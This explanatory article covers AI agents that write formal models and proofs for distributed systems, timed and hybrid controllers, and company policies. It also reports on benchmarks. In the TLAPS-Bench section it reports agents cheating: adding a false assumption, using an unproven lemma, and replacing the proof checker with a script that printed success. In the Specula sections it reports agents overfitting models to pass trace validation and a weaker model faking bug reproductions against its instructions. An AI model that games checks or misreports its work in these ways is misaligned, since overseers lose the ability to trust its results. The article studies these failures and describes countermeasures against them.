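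### From source code to small formal models

The agents begin with the properties, because these determine what the formal model must contain. They read the code, comments, tests, bug reports and revision history, and must cite evidence for every invariant they write. About a fifth of the invariants are protocol rules, such as Raft's limit of one leader per term, and the rest are specific to one codebase.

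The evidence mattered for MongoDB, a database whose replication follows Raft. A textbook invariant would require every committed entry to be on disk. But MongoDB has a faster setting that reports an entry as committed once a majority of servers hold it in memory. An agent found this change in the revision history and wrote a weaker invariant:

```
CommittedInLog == \A s \in Server : commitIndex[s] <= Len(log[s])
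```

This means no server may treat more entries as committed than its own log contains. The textbook version would have raised false alarms. However, the agent's comment above the formula describes a stronger rule, that a majority of servers hold every committed entry. The formula has no majority condition, so it would still hold if a leader committed an entry that no other server had. Citing evidence helps an agent find the right rule, but the formula it writes can still be weaker than that rule.

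The agents then write a reference model, which includes every behaviour that affects an invariant and omits the rest. For Papaya, a hash table that several threads can use at once, one invariant is that no entry gets lost. The reference model therefore includes the marker byte and pointer in each slot but not the hash function. In ScyllaDB's Raft code, a follower never moves its commit position past the entries it holds. The agent copied this limit into its model. Fable left a similar limit out of its etcd specifications in Dubray's test.

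Searching a whole reference model can take too long, so the agents derive smaller formal models from it, each for one scenario. They must also cite evidence for each scenario. In ScyllaDB, an agent found that developers had repeatedly patched the code that removes a server's vote, and that the patches were inconsistent. The resulting scenario exposed a new bug that can stall reads while a server is losing its vote.

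Another scenario, for etcd, looks for stale reads, in which a leader that has been replaced without knowing it answers a request with old data. The agent made the reference model smaller in three ways:

- It set the number of crashes to zero and allowed only two read requests.
- It replaced the whole election, with its votes and timeouts, with one action that picks a server whose log is recent enough to win.
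- It merged two actions into one step, because the states between them don't matter for this scenario.

In principle, every violation in a scenario model is also a violation in the reference model. But a search that finds no violations is much weaker evidence about the reference model, because a scenario model that omits crashes can't reveal a bug that requires a crash.

### A repair that fits every recording

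Before searching for bugs, the agents use trace validation to check the formal model against the real code. They add the logging themselves, whereas in SysMoBench a researcher added it. Logging can disturb multithreaded programs, so for these the tool records when each operation began and ended, and TLC looks for any order of operations that fits those times.

When a recording doesn't fit the formal model, an agent has to repair the model, and the easiest repair is to make it more permissive. If servers in the model may vote for anyone, every recorded election will fit. Cheng and colleagues call this overfitting and count it as reward hacking, in which an AI system meets the measured goal without doing the intended work. They add that human experts didn't repair formal models this way, so trace validation alone used to be a safer test.

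One such repair changed the formal model of Kudu's Raft code. In the real code, a follower that receives entries from the leader deletes later entries in its log only if they conflict with the new ones. To make the model fit a recording, the agent changed it so that the follower overwrites the rest of its log every time.

Suppose a follower's log contains entry 1. The leader sends message A, "after entry 1, add entry 2", and then message B, "after entry 1, add entries 2 and 3". The follower's final log depends on the order in which they arrive:

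| Order of arrival | Log under the correct rule | Log under the overfitted rule |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B, then A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

A recording in which A arrives first fits both rules. If A arrives late, the overfitted rule deletes entry 3, which the leader may already have committed. In a group of three servers, the leader might be the only one that still has the entry. One of the other two could then win the next election and commit a different entry 3. This would violate Raft's State Machine Safety property, which requires servers to agree on all committed entries. The agents had written that property as an invariant, and TLC, which also tries late messages, found the violation.

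Let T be the set of recorded runs, M the set of runs that the formal model allows, and I the set of runs in which every invariant holds. Trace validation requires T ⊆ M, and model checking requires M ⊆ I. Tightening the model too much therefore makes trace validation fail, and loosening it too much makes model checking fail.

Many formal models can satisfy both conditions, though, because T contains only a few of the real system's runs and I contains many runs the system cannot produce. A formal model can therefore pass both checks while omitting a real behaviour that nobody recorded or allowing an impossible one that no invariant forbids.

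A violated invariant can mean that the formal model is wrong, that the code has a bug, or that the invariant is wrong. Cheng and colleagues find that agents usually recognise a wrong invariant but often confuse modelling errors with bugs in the code. They argue that the loop corrects this confusion. If an agent mistakes a real bug for a modelling error and tightens the formal model to exclude it, trace validation will later reject the result.

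That argument works only if a recording contains the buggy behaviour. Suppose Kudu's real code did overwrite the log every time. The formal model would violate State Machine Safety, and an agent might "repair" it by adding the missing test for conflicts. Recordings in which messages arrive in order would still fit, so both checks would pass even though the formal model no longer contained the bug. Only a careful reading of the code would prevent this. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that mismatches, and any bugs that depend on them, can go undetected, and they offer no formal guarantee.

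### Triggering the bug in the real system

Once a formal model has passed both checks, TLC searches each scenario model, first exhaustively up to a fixed depth and then along long random paths. An agent tries to reproduce every violation in the real code. The counterexample gives the order of events, so the agent only has to force the program to follow it. It starts by calling the system as an ordinary client would. If that fails, it adds pauses between the calls, then sets up a starting condition such as a value left by a crash, and finally adds pauses inside the code. It is not allowed to insert an illegal state, call private functions directly or change the program's logic.

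The agents reproduced a deadlock this way in libgomp, the library that GCC-compiled programs use to run work on several threads. Threads wait for each other at a barrier. If an outside thread finishes a task after all the waiting threads have gone to sleep, it wakes one of them without marking that work is pending. The woken thread goes back to sleep, and the program hangs. The bug dated from 2021 and depended on exact timing, but adding one pause in the right place triggered it every time. A developer confirmed the bug.

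Trying to reproduce a violation in the real code also tests the formal model, since a violation that the code can't produce often points to a condition missing from the model. Of the violations that reached this stage, 47.5% were real bugs. Another 48.8% were false alarms, even though the formal models had already passed trace validation. The agents dismissed these with evidence from the system and used them to correct the formal model or its invariants.

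### Results on 48 systems

Specula found 249 bugs, of which 207 were new and 42 were known but unfixed. The team reported 89 to developers, who have confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Checking a system took 1.43 to 9.86 hours (median 3.69) and cost $19 to $168 (median $57).

Cheng and colleagues state that the tool has no false positives, because it reproduced every bug in code. Reproducing a behaviour shows that it is real, but whether it is a bug depends on the invariant, which an agent also wrote. The strongest evidence is therefore the 68 bugs that developers confirmed, 46 of which are in four projects. Developers have confirmed none of the 15 new bugs in MongoDB or the 10 in CometBFT, though the team may not have reported all of these.

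The agents found 49 of the 249 bugs while reading the code and writing the models. TLC found the other 200, including 187 through exhaustive search. Half of the counterexamples from that search had nine steps or fewer.

On five of the systems, Cheng and colleagues compared Specula with a plain coding agent and another that had the official TLA+ tools. They also tried Specula with weaker language models. The scores below come from SysMoBench, with invariants that the team wrote by hand.

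| Set-up | Language model | Conformance | Overall score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | Opus 4.8 | 70% | 81% | 2 |
| Agent with TLA+ tools | Opus 4.8 | 75% | 82% | 3 |
| Specula | Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 62 |
| Specula | Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 93% | 10 |
| Specula | Haiku 4.5 | 51% | 47% | 0 |

Specula repairs its formal models until they fit recordings, so its 100% conformance is unsurprising and the bug counts are more informative. With Sonnet, Specula wrote formal models that agreed with the code much better than the plain agent's did, but it found only a sixth as many bugs as it did with Opus. High conformance therefore doesn't reliably show that a formal model includes the behaviour in which bugs occur. Cheng and colleagues attribute the lower bug count to Sonnet analysing each project less deeply and so writing less complete formal models.

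The plain agents also reported false bugs, five without the TLA+ tools and two with them. In one case, the agent's invariant assumed that a program had verified a certificate at a point where the protocol doesn't guarantee this. But the plain agents cost much less to run than Specula, so the comparison doesn't show what they would find with the same budget. On average, they cost $2 to $6 without the tools, depending on the system, while Specula cost $29 to $168.

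Specula cost more per bug with a weaker language model, about $59 with Sonnet compared with about $16 with Opus. Of the 39 false bugs that reached reproduction with Sonnet, the model tested 33 as instructed and eventually dismissed them. It faked reproductions of the other six by inserting illegal states into the running system, which the instructions forbid and Opus never did.

The agents had to repair the formal model in all 48 systems, the invariants in 36 and the logging in 33. One round fixed 91.3% of the errors in formal models and invariants. These figures show that first drafts are unreliable, but the team didn't test how many bugs Specula would find without the loops.

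The hardest error to fix came from SONiC, an operating system for network switches. An agent had written an invariant that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. TLC kept finding exceptions, such as a handover from one gateway to the other. The agent judged each one legitimate and revised the invariant four times. Cheng and colleagues consider the final version correct. The same process could weaken an invariant until it permits a real bug, so they require the agent to give evidence for every revision.

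### Proving that a design has no such bug

A reproduced bug is real even if the formal model was poor. Showing there are no bugs is harder, because the conclusion depends on the formal model, the invariants and the limits of the search. Tolmach and Klaus make this point in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), which they wrote for a company that sells verification. They consider AI an excellent way to find bugs with formal methods, but argue that an automated run does not yet establish that the code is correct.

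Model checking can miss an error that lies outside the limits of the search, as happened with MongoDB's specification for transactions. A transaction should see the database as it was at one moment. The specification allowed a transaction to go through two routers, the servers that pass requests on, and each router could use a different moment. The model checking had covered only one router, so the error could not appear.

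An AI agent found the error while Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) were preparing *TLAPS-Bench*, a benchmark for proofs. Some of these researchers also worked on Specula. The TLA+ Proof System (TLAPS) checks proofs that a property holds for any number of servers or routers. It splits each proof step into small claims and passes them to automatic provers.

As with the spinlock, the difficulty is finding an inductive invariant. Raft's rule that a term has at most one leader is not inductive. Suppose server 1 leads term 5, while server 2 is still a candidate in term 5 but already has votes from a majority. This state satisfies the rule, but server 2 can become a second leader in its next step. The proof needs a stronger statement that excludes this state: *every leader has votes from a majority, and no server votes for two candidates in the same term*. The state is excluded because any two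 majorities share at least one server, which would have had to vote for both candidates.

The benchmark removes all such helper statements, so the agent has to find them. The agent may use TLC to test a guess before trying to prove it. TLC starts from states that satisfy the guess, takes one step from each and reports any step after which the guess is false.

Agents cheated here too. In a proof about ZooKeeper, one agent added a false assumption, from which anything follows. Another used a helper statement without proving it. A third replaced the proof checker with a script that printed "All 214 obligations proved." The benchmark therefore keeps the specification read-only, requires a proof of every helper statement, and checks the final answer on a clean system.

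The full TLAPS-Bench collection has 265 properties from 95 specifications, and the team tested OpenAI's language models on 70 hard ones. The team left out classic protocols such as Paxos because agents already prove them, according to Metadata's *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a blog post by a team member. GPT-6.1 Sol did best, proving 31 of the 70 (44.3%) in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. Sol's attempts cost $329 in total, or about $11 for each property it proved.

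Sol's successes were concentrated in a few specifications. It proved all 15 properties of one cache protocol and all 5 of a hash table, but 11 of the other 50 properties. For the formal model of etcd's Raft from Specula, Sol proved that each term has one leader and that logs match, but not that committed logs agree or that committed entries survive. It proved none of the 18 properties for ZooKeeper.

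Most failed attempts lacked a strong enough invariant or never connected the helper statements to the goal. Even after writing about 13,000 lines, GPT-5.6 Terra proved neither of ZooKeeper's two leadership properties. Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and certain messages still in transit as claims of support for a leader, which let one argument cover many different actions.

Agents do better when someone supplies the invariant. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026) starts from an invariant for an abstract version of Raft. The invariant combines 12 smaller statements from earlier research. TLAPS couldn't verify it automatically, but Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the missing proofs.

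### Proofs for two Raft libraries

Raft has had a proof for years, but the proof doesn't guarantee that programs based on Raft are correct. Engineers change the protocol to make it faster and add features that the proof doesn't cover. Lim reports in *finding bugs in raft implementations* that the testing company Antithesis found bugs in every Raft implementation it tested.

In November 2026, the company went further and proved safety properties for formal models of two widely used Raft libraries, from etcd and HashiCorp. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) is by Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne, the TLA+ teacher who had criticised AI-written specifications for their obvious properties. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the formal models from the code. People reviewed the safety properties, chose which features to include and specified scenarios for model checking, so the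 process was less automatic than Specula's.

The team alternated between model checking, testing the real libraries and attempting proofs. Each method exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the formal models. The team patched the bugs and revised the models until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched the models.

The finished proofs cover three core properties:

- **Election Safety:** a term has at most one leader.
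- **Leader Completeness:** every later leader has all the committed entries.
- **State Machine Safety:** servers never apply different entries at the same position.

Both formal models include snapshots and leadership transfers. The etcd model also includes changes to the group of servers, where etcd deliberately departs from the published protocol.

The proofs apply to the designs after Antithesis added its fixes and workarounds, so they give no guarantee for an unpatched copy of either library. They also cover only the features in the formal models.

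The link between the formal models and the code still depends on test runs, so the models may be wrong about behaviour that the runs did not record. An agent that revises a formal model until a proof succeeds may also leave out behaviour that makes the proof harder. TLAPS-Bench avoids this by fixing the specification in advance, while Antithesis relies on its test runs to expose any omission. Antithesis sells that kind of testing, so it has an interest in presenting it as sufficient, but it has published the formal models and proofs for others to examine.

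Proofs about compiled code avoid this gap. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. As Antithesis points out, that work covers only single-threaded code, while Raft servers do many things at once.

Also, all three properties are safety properties. In HashiCorp's library, Specula found that a leader with a stalled disk keeps sending the signals that stop other servers from holding an election. The group can then neither commit new entries nor replace its leader. This violates none of the three properties, because servers that have stopped making progress never disagree.

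## Timed and physical systems

The TLA+ models of Raft record the order of events but not how long anything takes, so a server's timeout can fire at any moment. This works for a database, whose safety shouldn't depend on timing. But formal models need clocks, and often physics, to describe systems such as a conveyor belt where a piston has to strike at the right moment or a car that has to stop before it reaches an obstacle.

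### Clocks and differential equations

A timed automaton has locations, such as "waiting" or "pushing", and clocks that all run at the same speed. A step from one location to another can reset a clock to zero. It can also have a guard, a condition on the clocks that must hold for the step to happen but doesn't force it. A location can have a time limit, and the system must leave by the time the limit runs out.

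*UPPAAi* (Dolog, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a belt that carries red and black boxes, and a piston that should push off the black ones. A sensor detects each box 9 time units after it enters the belt, and the piston can reach the box between 81 and 90 units after it enters. When the sensor detects a black box, the controller resets a clock x. The piston strikes when x reaches 75, which is 84 units after the box entered the belt.

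UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata, can search all possible timings of a system by treating ranges of clock values as single cases. It also has a statistical mode that simulates many random runs to estimate how likely an event is. If a formal model contains differential equations, UPPAAL can simulate it and estimate probabilities but can't search it exhaustively.

Hybrid models combine discrete decisions with continuous change, which they describe with differential equations. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) defines a hybrid automaton as having a set of modes, each with its own equations for how the variables change. Jumps between modes have guards and can reset variables.

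Take a car that drives at 20 m/s and brakes fully as soon as its radar detects an obstacle 40 m ahead. While it brakes, the distance d shrinks at rate v, the car's speed, and v falls at a constant rate b. In symbols, d′ = −v and v′ = −b. Let b be 6 m/s². To prove that the car stops in time, it is enough to show that this inequality holds throughout:

v² < 2bd

It holds when braking starts, because 400 is less than 2 × 6 × 40 = 480. During braking both sides fall at the same rate, 2bv, so the difference stays at 80. The distance therefore never reaches zero, and the car stops after 33 m with about 7 m to spare.

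KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid models, checks proofs of this kind. Platzer (2019) explains in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that fewer than 2,000 lines of the program have to be correct for its proofs to be trustworthy. A proof covers infinitely many speeds and distances, and can leave b as a symbol instead of a number. However, someone usually has to find the inequality, which is an inductive invariant like the one for the spinlock.

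### Claude in the UPPAAL editor

UPPAAi connects a language model to UPPAAL. The user says what they want, the language model edits the formal model and writes the properties, and UPPAAL checks them. Dolog and colleagues report seven case studies with Claude, three of which started from existing formal models.

The belt was one of these, and it had a bug. Suppose two black boxes enter the belt at times 0 and 10. The sensor detects the first at 9 and resets the timer x, then detects the second at 19 and resets x again. The piston strikes at 94, which is right for the second box but too late for the first. Claude suspected the bug at once, confirmed it with two UPPAAL queries and gave each black box its own timer. It then restored the single timer to check whether the properties would fail. They did, so the earlier pass was not vacuous.

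Claude also argued that eight timers are enough for any number of boxes, because boxes are at least 10 units apart and take 75 units to get from the sensor to the piston. The argument is sound, but UPPAAL didn't check it. The largest version UPPAAL verified had eight black boxes and eight timers, so there were always enough timers. The session took 17 minutes, and the researchers say they had never developed this formal model as far themselves.

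In another session a beginner asked about Fischer's protocol, which uses timing to keep two processes from being in the critical section at once. A process that wants to enter has to write its number into a shared variable within 2 time units. It then waits until more than 2 units have passed and enters if its number is still there. Claude predicted that removing the condition that forces a process to write in time would let two processes in at once. UPPAAL showed that it doesn't, because a separate guard permits the write only within the time limit. Claude had confused these two conditions. Removing the first one instead means that a process that misses its chance to write can get stuck.

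The third case is about network switches that open and close their gates on a fixed schedule so that urgent traffic arrives on time. Claude built the formal model from a research paper. For clocks that could be off by up to 3 ticks, Claude predicted that a message would miss its deadline in 1 of 64 cases, or 1.6%. UPPAAL's statistical mode estimated between 2.7% and 3.8%. An exhaustive check of every combination of clock errors then found a second failing case, for a total of 2 in 64, or 3.1%. Comparing the two modes also revealed three defects in the version of the model that Claude had written for the statistical mode.

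UPPAAL's result depended on how the formal model described clock errors, and UPPAAL could not determine which description was right. If each clock has a consistent error, the schedule tolerates errors of up to 2 ticks. With a simpler formal model that gives every event its own random delay, UPPAAL finds missed deadlines even when the clocks are perfect. The user had asked for consistent errors, but someone who knew less about network hardware might have accepted the simpler model and rejected a working schedule.

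Avoiding overflow was a nearly vacuous test of a learned controller for a storm water pond, because opening and closing the outlet at random seldom let the pond overflow, and the learned controller did no better. The learned controller did keep more water in the pond, which was supposed to hold at least 1 m. The level averaged 1.32 m, compared with 0.22 m under random control, but it still fell below the minimum at some point in 58% of simulated days.

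Dolog and colleagues, who work on UPPAAL, call Claude's formal models and queries "of the highest quality". They add that each case was a single session and that they judged the quality rather than measured it. No benchmark seems to exist for how often language models write correct models for UPPAAL or for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems. The evidence for both is case studies at best.

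### Two measurements

Hybrid models do have a small benchmark. *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) tests three OpenAI language models on 20 physics problems about motion. In one, the task is to find the average speed of a point that covers half of a distance at speed v₀ and the rest at v₁ for half the remaining time and v₂ for the other half. The language model had to describe the motion in a logic that KeYmaera X can read, leaving the average speed as an unknown. A program then computed the average speeds that the description allows and compared them with the known answer, 2v₀(v₁ + v₂) / (2v₀ + v₁ + v₂).

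The check is strict enough to catch subtle mistakes. The paper shows a plausible description of this problem that allows each phase to last zero seconds. The point then doesn't move, and any average speed satisfies the description. Even after this is fixed, the textbook answer is correct only if the distance isn't zero and the speeds are positive, conditions the textbook doesn't state. A separate test rejects descriptions in which too few variables change, so that a language model can't pass by writing down the answer.

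Each language model had five attempts per problem, with up to three syntax corrections per attempt, and was scored on its best attempt. With worked examples in the prompt, o3 solved 70% of the problems, GPT-4.1 45% and GPT-4o 20%. For the six problems that none of them solved, the best attempts may have been correct but were too complex for the checker. o3's true success rate over five attempts may therefore be higher than 70%, though its rate for a single attempt could be well below that. All three language models date from 2024 or 2025. The method needs the right answer in advance, which nobody has for a new machine.

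A much larger test, *SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 101 tasks in ten fields, from batteries to aircraft. It uses Simulink, which many engineers use to build and simulate block diagrams of physical systems. In each task, an agent must build a working Simulink model from a specification. The model qualifies if it contains the required parts, connects them correctly and produces usable output. The researchers then simulate it in about six scenarios that the agent has not seen, such as a heavier load or a fault, and score it on up to six qualities, including accuracy and recovery.

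| Language model | Runs in Simulink | Qualifies | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 77% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 76% | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88% | 61% | 28.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 81% | 54% | 25.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 48% | 13% | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14% | 6% | 1.6 |

The reference systems score 96, and Opus's qualifying models averaged about 56. Any model that doesn't qualify scores zero. The qualities are multiplied together, so one serious weakness lowers the whole score. The scores agree closely with two engineers' ratings, but they don't measure how many requirements a model meets.

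As with planning files, a model's resemblance to the reference poorly predicted its quality. Experts judged 39 of the models Opus wrote to be similar in structure to the reference, but seven of these scored zero. Three of the 13 that looked quite different were in the top quarter.

On ten tasks that Opus had done well, its average score fell from 78 to 8 when it could still build and compile models but not simulate them. Choosing tasks that had gone well exaggerates the drop slightly. All of these scores come from simulation, not from proofs.

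### Proofs about formal models that people wrote

Language models have done better at proving properties of hybrid models than these results might suggest. In *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 helped verify all five case studies and find control strategies for four. The researchers, not GPT-5, wrote the hybrid models, including the equations and the safety requirements. GPT-5 wrote proof scripts and guessed strategies, and KeYmaera X and the solver Z3 checked them.

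One case is a forest where foxes, say, eat rabbits. Rangers must keep both populations above a minimum and can add animals of either kind, but they don't know how long they will have to wait for the next opportunity. The number of rabbits x and the number of foxes y follow the Lotka-Volterra equations:

x′ = ax − bxy
y′ = dxy − gy

Both rates of change are zero when x = g/d and y = a/b. If the rangers bring the populations to exactly these numbers, the populations stay constant. The plan works only if neither population is already too large, because the rangers can't remove animals. GPT-5 turned this idea into a 49-line proof script.

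The existing automation in KeYmaera X proved none of the five cases. GPT-5 proved two when it saw the full history of its failed attempts, and all five when it summarised what it had learned after each one. Eight runs per case cost between $6 and $16 in total. One of the cases, a cooling system for a nuclear plant, had taken an expert three days to prove. GPT-5's first four runs on it took 47 minutes.

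The researchers gave GPT-5 the hybrid models without some of the starting conditions, and a hint in English about the kind of solution they wanted. GPT-5 had to find both a strategy and the conditions under which it works. The one case it failed on was probably the cooling system, the only case that used up its $10 budget. When the researchers removed the initial planning step, GPT-5 still found verified strategies for three cases, but one was not the kind they had asked for.

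KeYmaera X rejects a faulty proof script, but no check would catch a mistake in the equations. The forest proof assumes that rangers can add any real number of animals, including fractions of an animal, and that they know exactly how many there are. If they miscount, the populations rise and fall in cycles, and one of them may drop below its minimum if that minimum is close to the balance point.

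### A wet road

The car example has the same weakness. Suppose a language model wrote the car's formal model and took the braking deceleration, 6 m/s², from a table for dry roads. On a wet road the brakes achieve only 4 m/s². The car then needs 50 m to stop but has only 40 m, so it hits the obstacle at 8.9 m/s, about 32 km/h. The proof is still correct, but it only covers cars that brake at 6 m/s². Platzer illustrates this with a file containing a safety proof for a bouncing ball. Renaming the file from `bouncing-ball.kyx` to `car.kyx` does not make any car safer.

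| Braking | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Result with 40 m available | Highest speed that is safe with 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² (dry) | 33 m | Stops 7 m short | 21.9 m/s |
| 4 m/s² (wet) | 50 m | Hits at 8.9 m/s | 17.9 m/s |
| 1 m/s² (ice) | 200 m | Hits at 17.9 m/s | 8.9 m/s |

One remedy is to prove safety for a range of braking values. If the brakes always achieve at least 4 m/s², the inequality v² < 8d is enough. When the car brakes at B m/s², the left side falls at rate 2Bv and the right side at 8v. The left side therefore falls at least as fast whenever B is 4 or more, and the inequality stays true even if B changes as the car drives from a puddle onto dry asphalt.

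The car must then drive more slowly, at no more than 17.9 m/s (64 km/h) with the same radar, even on dry days when 21.9 m/s (79 km/h) would be safe. Covering ice as well lowers the limit to 32 km/h. Other uncertainties increase the distance the car needs. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) allows for obstacles that approach at up to a speed V, which adds V × v/b. Someone walking towards the car at 2 m/s for the 5 seconds it needs to stop on a wet road adds 10 m.

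The other remedy is to check during the drive whether the world still behaves like the formal model. ModelPlex, a method built into KeYmaera X, derives such a check from the safety proof. The check is a formula that compares successive measurements, and it comes with a proof that the system stays safe as long as the formula holds. Part of the check applies to the controller's commands before they take effect. If the car's software issues a command to keep driving when it should brake, the check blocks the command and a simple fallback controller brakes instead.

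The rest of the check looks at the car's actual motion, and this part can detect the wet road. Suppose the monitor reads the speed every 0.1 seconds. The formal model predicts a drop of 0.6 m/s between readings, but the real drop is 0.4 m/s. If each reading can be off by 0.1 m/s, any measured drop from 0.4 to 0.8 m/s fits the formal model, so a single pair of readings may not raise an alarm. After half a second, the predicted drop is 3 m/s and the real drop is 2 m/s, a difference too large for measurement error to explain. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) adds memory of earlier readings to ModelPlex by carrying forward limits on what the true value can be.

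For this car the alarm comes too late. After half a second it has 30.5 m left and needs 40.5 m, and the brakes are already fully on. Mitsch and Platzer point out that software can discard a bad command but cannot undo motion that has already happened. Braking earlier and more gently wouldn't have helped either, because the car can slow down at 2 m/s² on both roads, so the monitor couldn't have used that braking to learn about the limit. The monitor is useful only if the car has some distance in reserve when the alarm sounds, or if the alarm makes it drive more slowly afterwards. It works best together with a proof over a range, where it warns that the road has become worse than the range allows.

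Monitors also take effort to produce and can be wrong. Mitsch and Platzer derived one for a water tank in a few seconds, but one for a ground robot with imprecise sensors took about half an hour, and its formula had 10,980 operators. Somebody also has to design the fallback and know how large the sensor errors can get. In simulations with perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With imprecise sensors on the water tank, 6% of the steps the monitor accepted did not fit the formal model, and it raised false alarms on 7% of the steps that did fit.

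An overly exact formal model causes false alarms. Platzer's proof that a bouncing ball never rises above its starting height assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. Real balls always lose some speed, so a monitor that checks a ball against this model raises an alarm at the first bounce, even though the ball stays well below the height limit. If the model allowed the ball to keep any fraction of its speed, from none to all, these alarms would stop and the height limit would still hold.

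## Company policies and access rules translated into logic

Refund conditions, leave policies and access rules exist only as text, so people can compare a formal model of them only with their own reading of that text. They can't measure what a staff handbook means by "a year's service" in the way they can measure how quickly a car slows down on a wet road.

Companies have a practical reason to translate their policies into logic, since their chatbots answer questions about those policies and a wrongly promised refund can have legal consequences. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, that tests such answers against formalized rules. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) first described it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, and An, Bayless and colleagues published a revised version in 2026.

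### Two translations

The first translation happens once per policy. Software splits the document into passages, and a language model turns each passage into variables and rules. The software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules. People can inspect, test and correct the result before anyone uses it.

The second translation happens every time the chatbot answers a question. Language models turn the question and answer into a premise, which contains the facts of the case, and a conclusion, which is what the answer claims. Both use the variables from the first translation. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, then checks whether the conclusion follows. It searches for a case in which the rules and the premise are true but the conclusion is false. If there is none,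 the conclusion follows from them.

| Verdict | What the solver found |
|---|---|
| Impossible | The premise contradicts the rules |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the rules and the premise |
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and the premise |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion can be true or false |

The solver has to test for "Impossible" first, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. When An and colleagues formalized Ryanair's refund policy, one rule gave no refund to passengers who missed a flight that operated, and another gave a refund to passengers the airline had refused to board. The rules contradicted each other for a passenger in both situations, so without the first test the solver could have proved both that the passenger gets a refund and that they don't. The second rule was an exception from a later part of the document, and the language model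 had failed to connect it to the first.

A solver is most useful when several rules interact. In another example from the paper, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season. The ordinary price with tax is $35.75, and a chatbot answers that the money isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged this answer correct, but the solver found a cheaper option, which is to buy $15 of credit for $9. Buying the credit reduces the senior discount and raises the fee to $38.125, of which the credit covers $15. The remaining $23.125 plus the $9 comes to $32.125, or $35.34 with 10% tax. The verdict is "Satisfiable" because the chatbot's answer is right for a visitor who buys no credit and wrong for one who does.

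Even this verdict depends on what the policy means by "the final expense", the amount it taxes. In the formal model, this is what the visitor spends. If it is instead the whole fee of $38.125, the tax is $3.81, buying credit brings the total to $35.94, and the chatbot was right.

### An employee who switched from part-time

Suppose a handbook gives parental leave only to "full-time employees with a year's service". Dana worked part-time for 10 months, then switched to full-time 8 months ago. A chatbot tells her she qualifies.

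Here are two ways to formalize the rule. In this notation the operator comes first, so `(>= x 12)` means x is at least 12.

```
A:  (= qualifies (and fullTimeNow (>= monthsEmployed 12)))
B:  (= qualifies (and fullTimeNow (>= monthsFullTime 12)))
```

Under rule A, Dana works full-time and has 18 months of employment, so the chatbot's answer is valid. Under rule B, only her 8 full-time months count, so the answer is invalid. Both rules are defensible, because "service" often means all the time someone has worked for an employer, but the company may have meant a year of full-time service. Each verdict follows from the rule given to the solver, but the solver can't determine which rule the company intended.

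The words "and to nobody else" matter too. Without them, a literal translation of reading B would state only that people with 12 full-time months qualify. Nothing would follow about Dana, so the verdict would be "Satisfiable". Policies often leave these words out because readers supply them. For example, An and colleagues' instructions for language models acting as judges include a policy that gives parental leave to employees with at least a year of service, and they label a claim to leave after three months "Invalid". That label is correct only if the policy means that *only* those employees get leave.

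### What agreement between translations catches

Language models can also make mistakes when they translate an individual question and answer. Amazon's service therefore uses several language models, three in the main tests, to translate the same text independently. The solver checks whether their translations are logically equivalent, so two ways of writing the same formula count as agreement. By default, all the translations must agree. If they don't, the service reports an ambiguous translation and shows a case where two of them differ.

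An and colleagues tested the service on 563 question-answer pairs about 59 documents. 377 of the answers were correct and 186 were incorrect. The researchers had created most of the incorrect ones by removing a necessary condition or changing the answer. They ran each pair three times, for 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the formalized policies beforehand.

| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness |
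|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 317 (28.0%) | 98.4% |
| Three translations, two must agree | 14 | 191 (16.9%) | 99.2% |
| Three translations, all must agree | 10 | 169 (14.9%) | 99.4% |
| Three language models as judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 (32.4%) | 98.2% |

Soundness here is the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so for full agreement it is 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. However, full agreement leaves 85% of the correct answers unvalidated.

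This definition is more generous than the word "soundness" suggests. A service that approved nothing would score 100%, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. The score also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. The service approved 1.8% of the wrong answers, so if nine in ten answers were wrong, its soundness would fall to about 98.4%.

Much of the advantage of Amazon's service over language models as judges comes from approving answers less often. Of the answers it approved, 5.6% were wrong, compared with 7.6% for the three judges. Each approval also comes with the formula and the rules behind it, so a person can check the reasoning.

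An and colleagues argue that a withheld approval isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the question to a person. On six businesses' policies, which people had corrected first, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. Some increase is expected from any repair loop, so better evidence comes from 14 questions that the source documents don't answer. After up to ten rounds, the service had approved an answer to one of these questions, while four other checkers had each approved answers to between 9 and 14.

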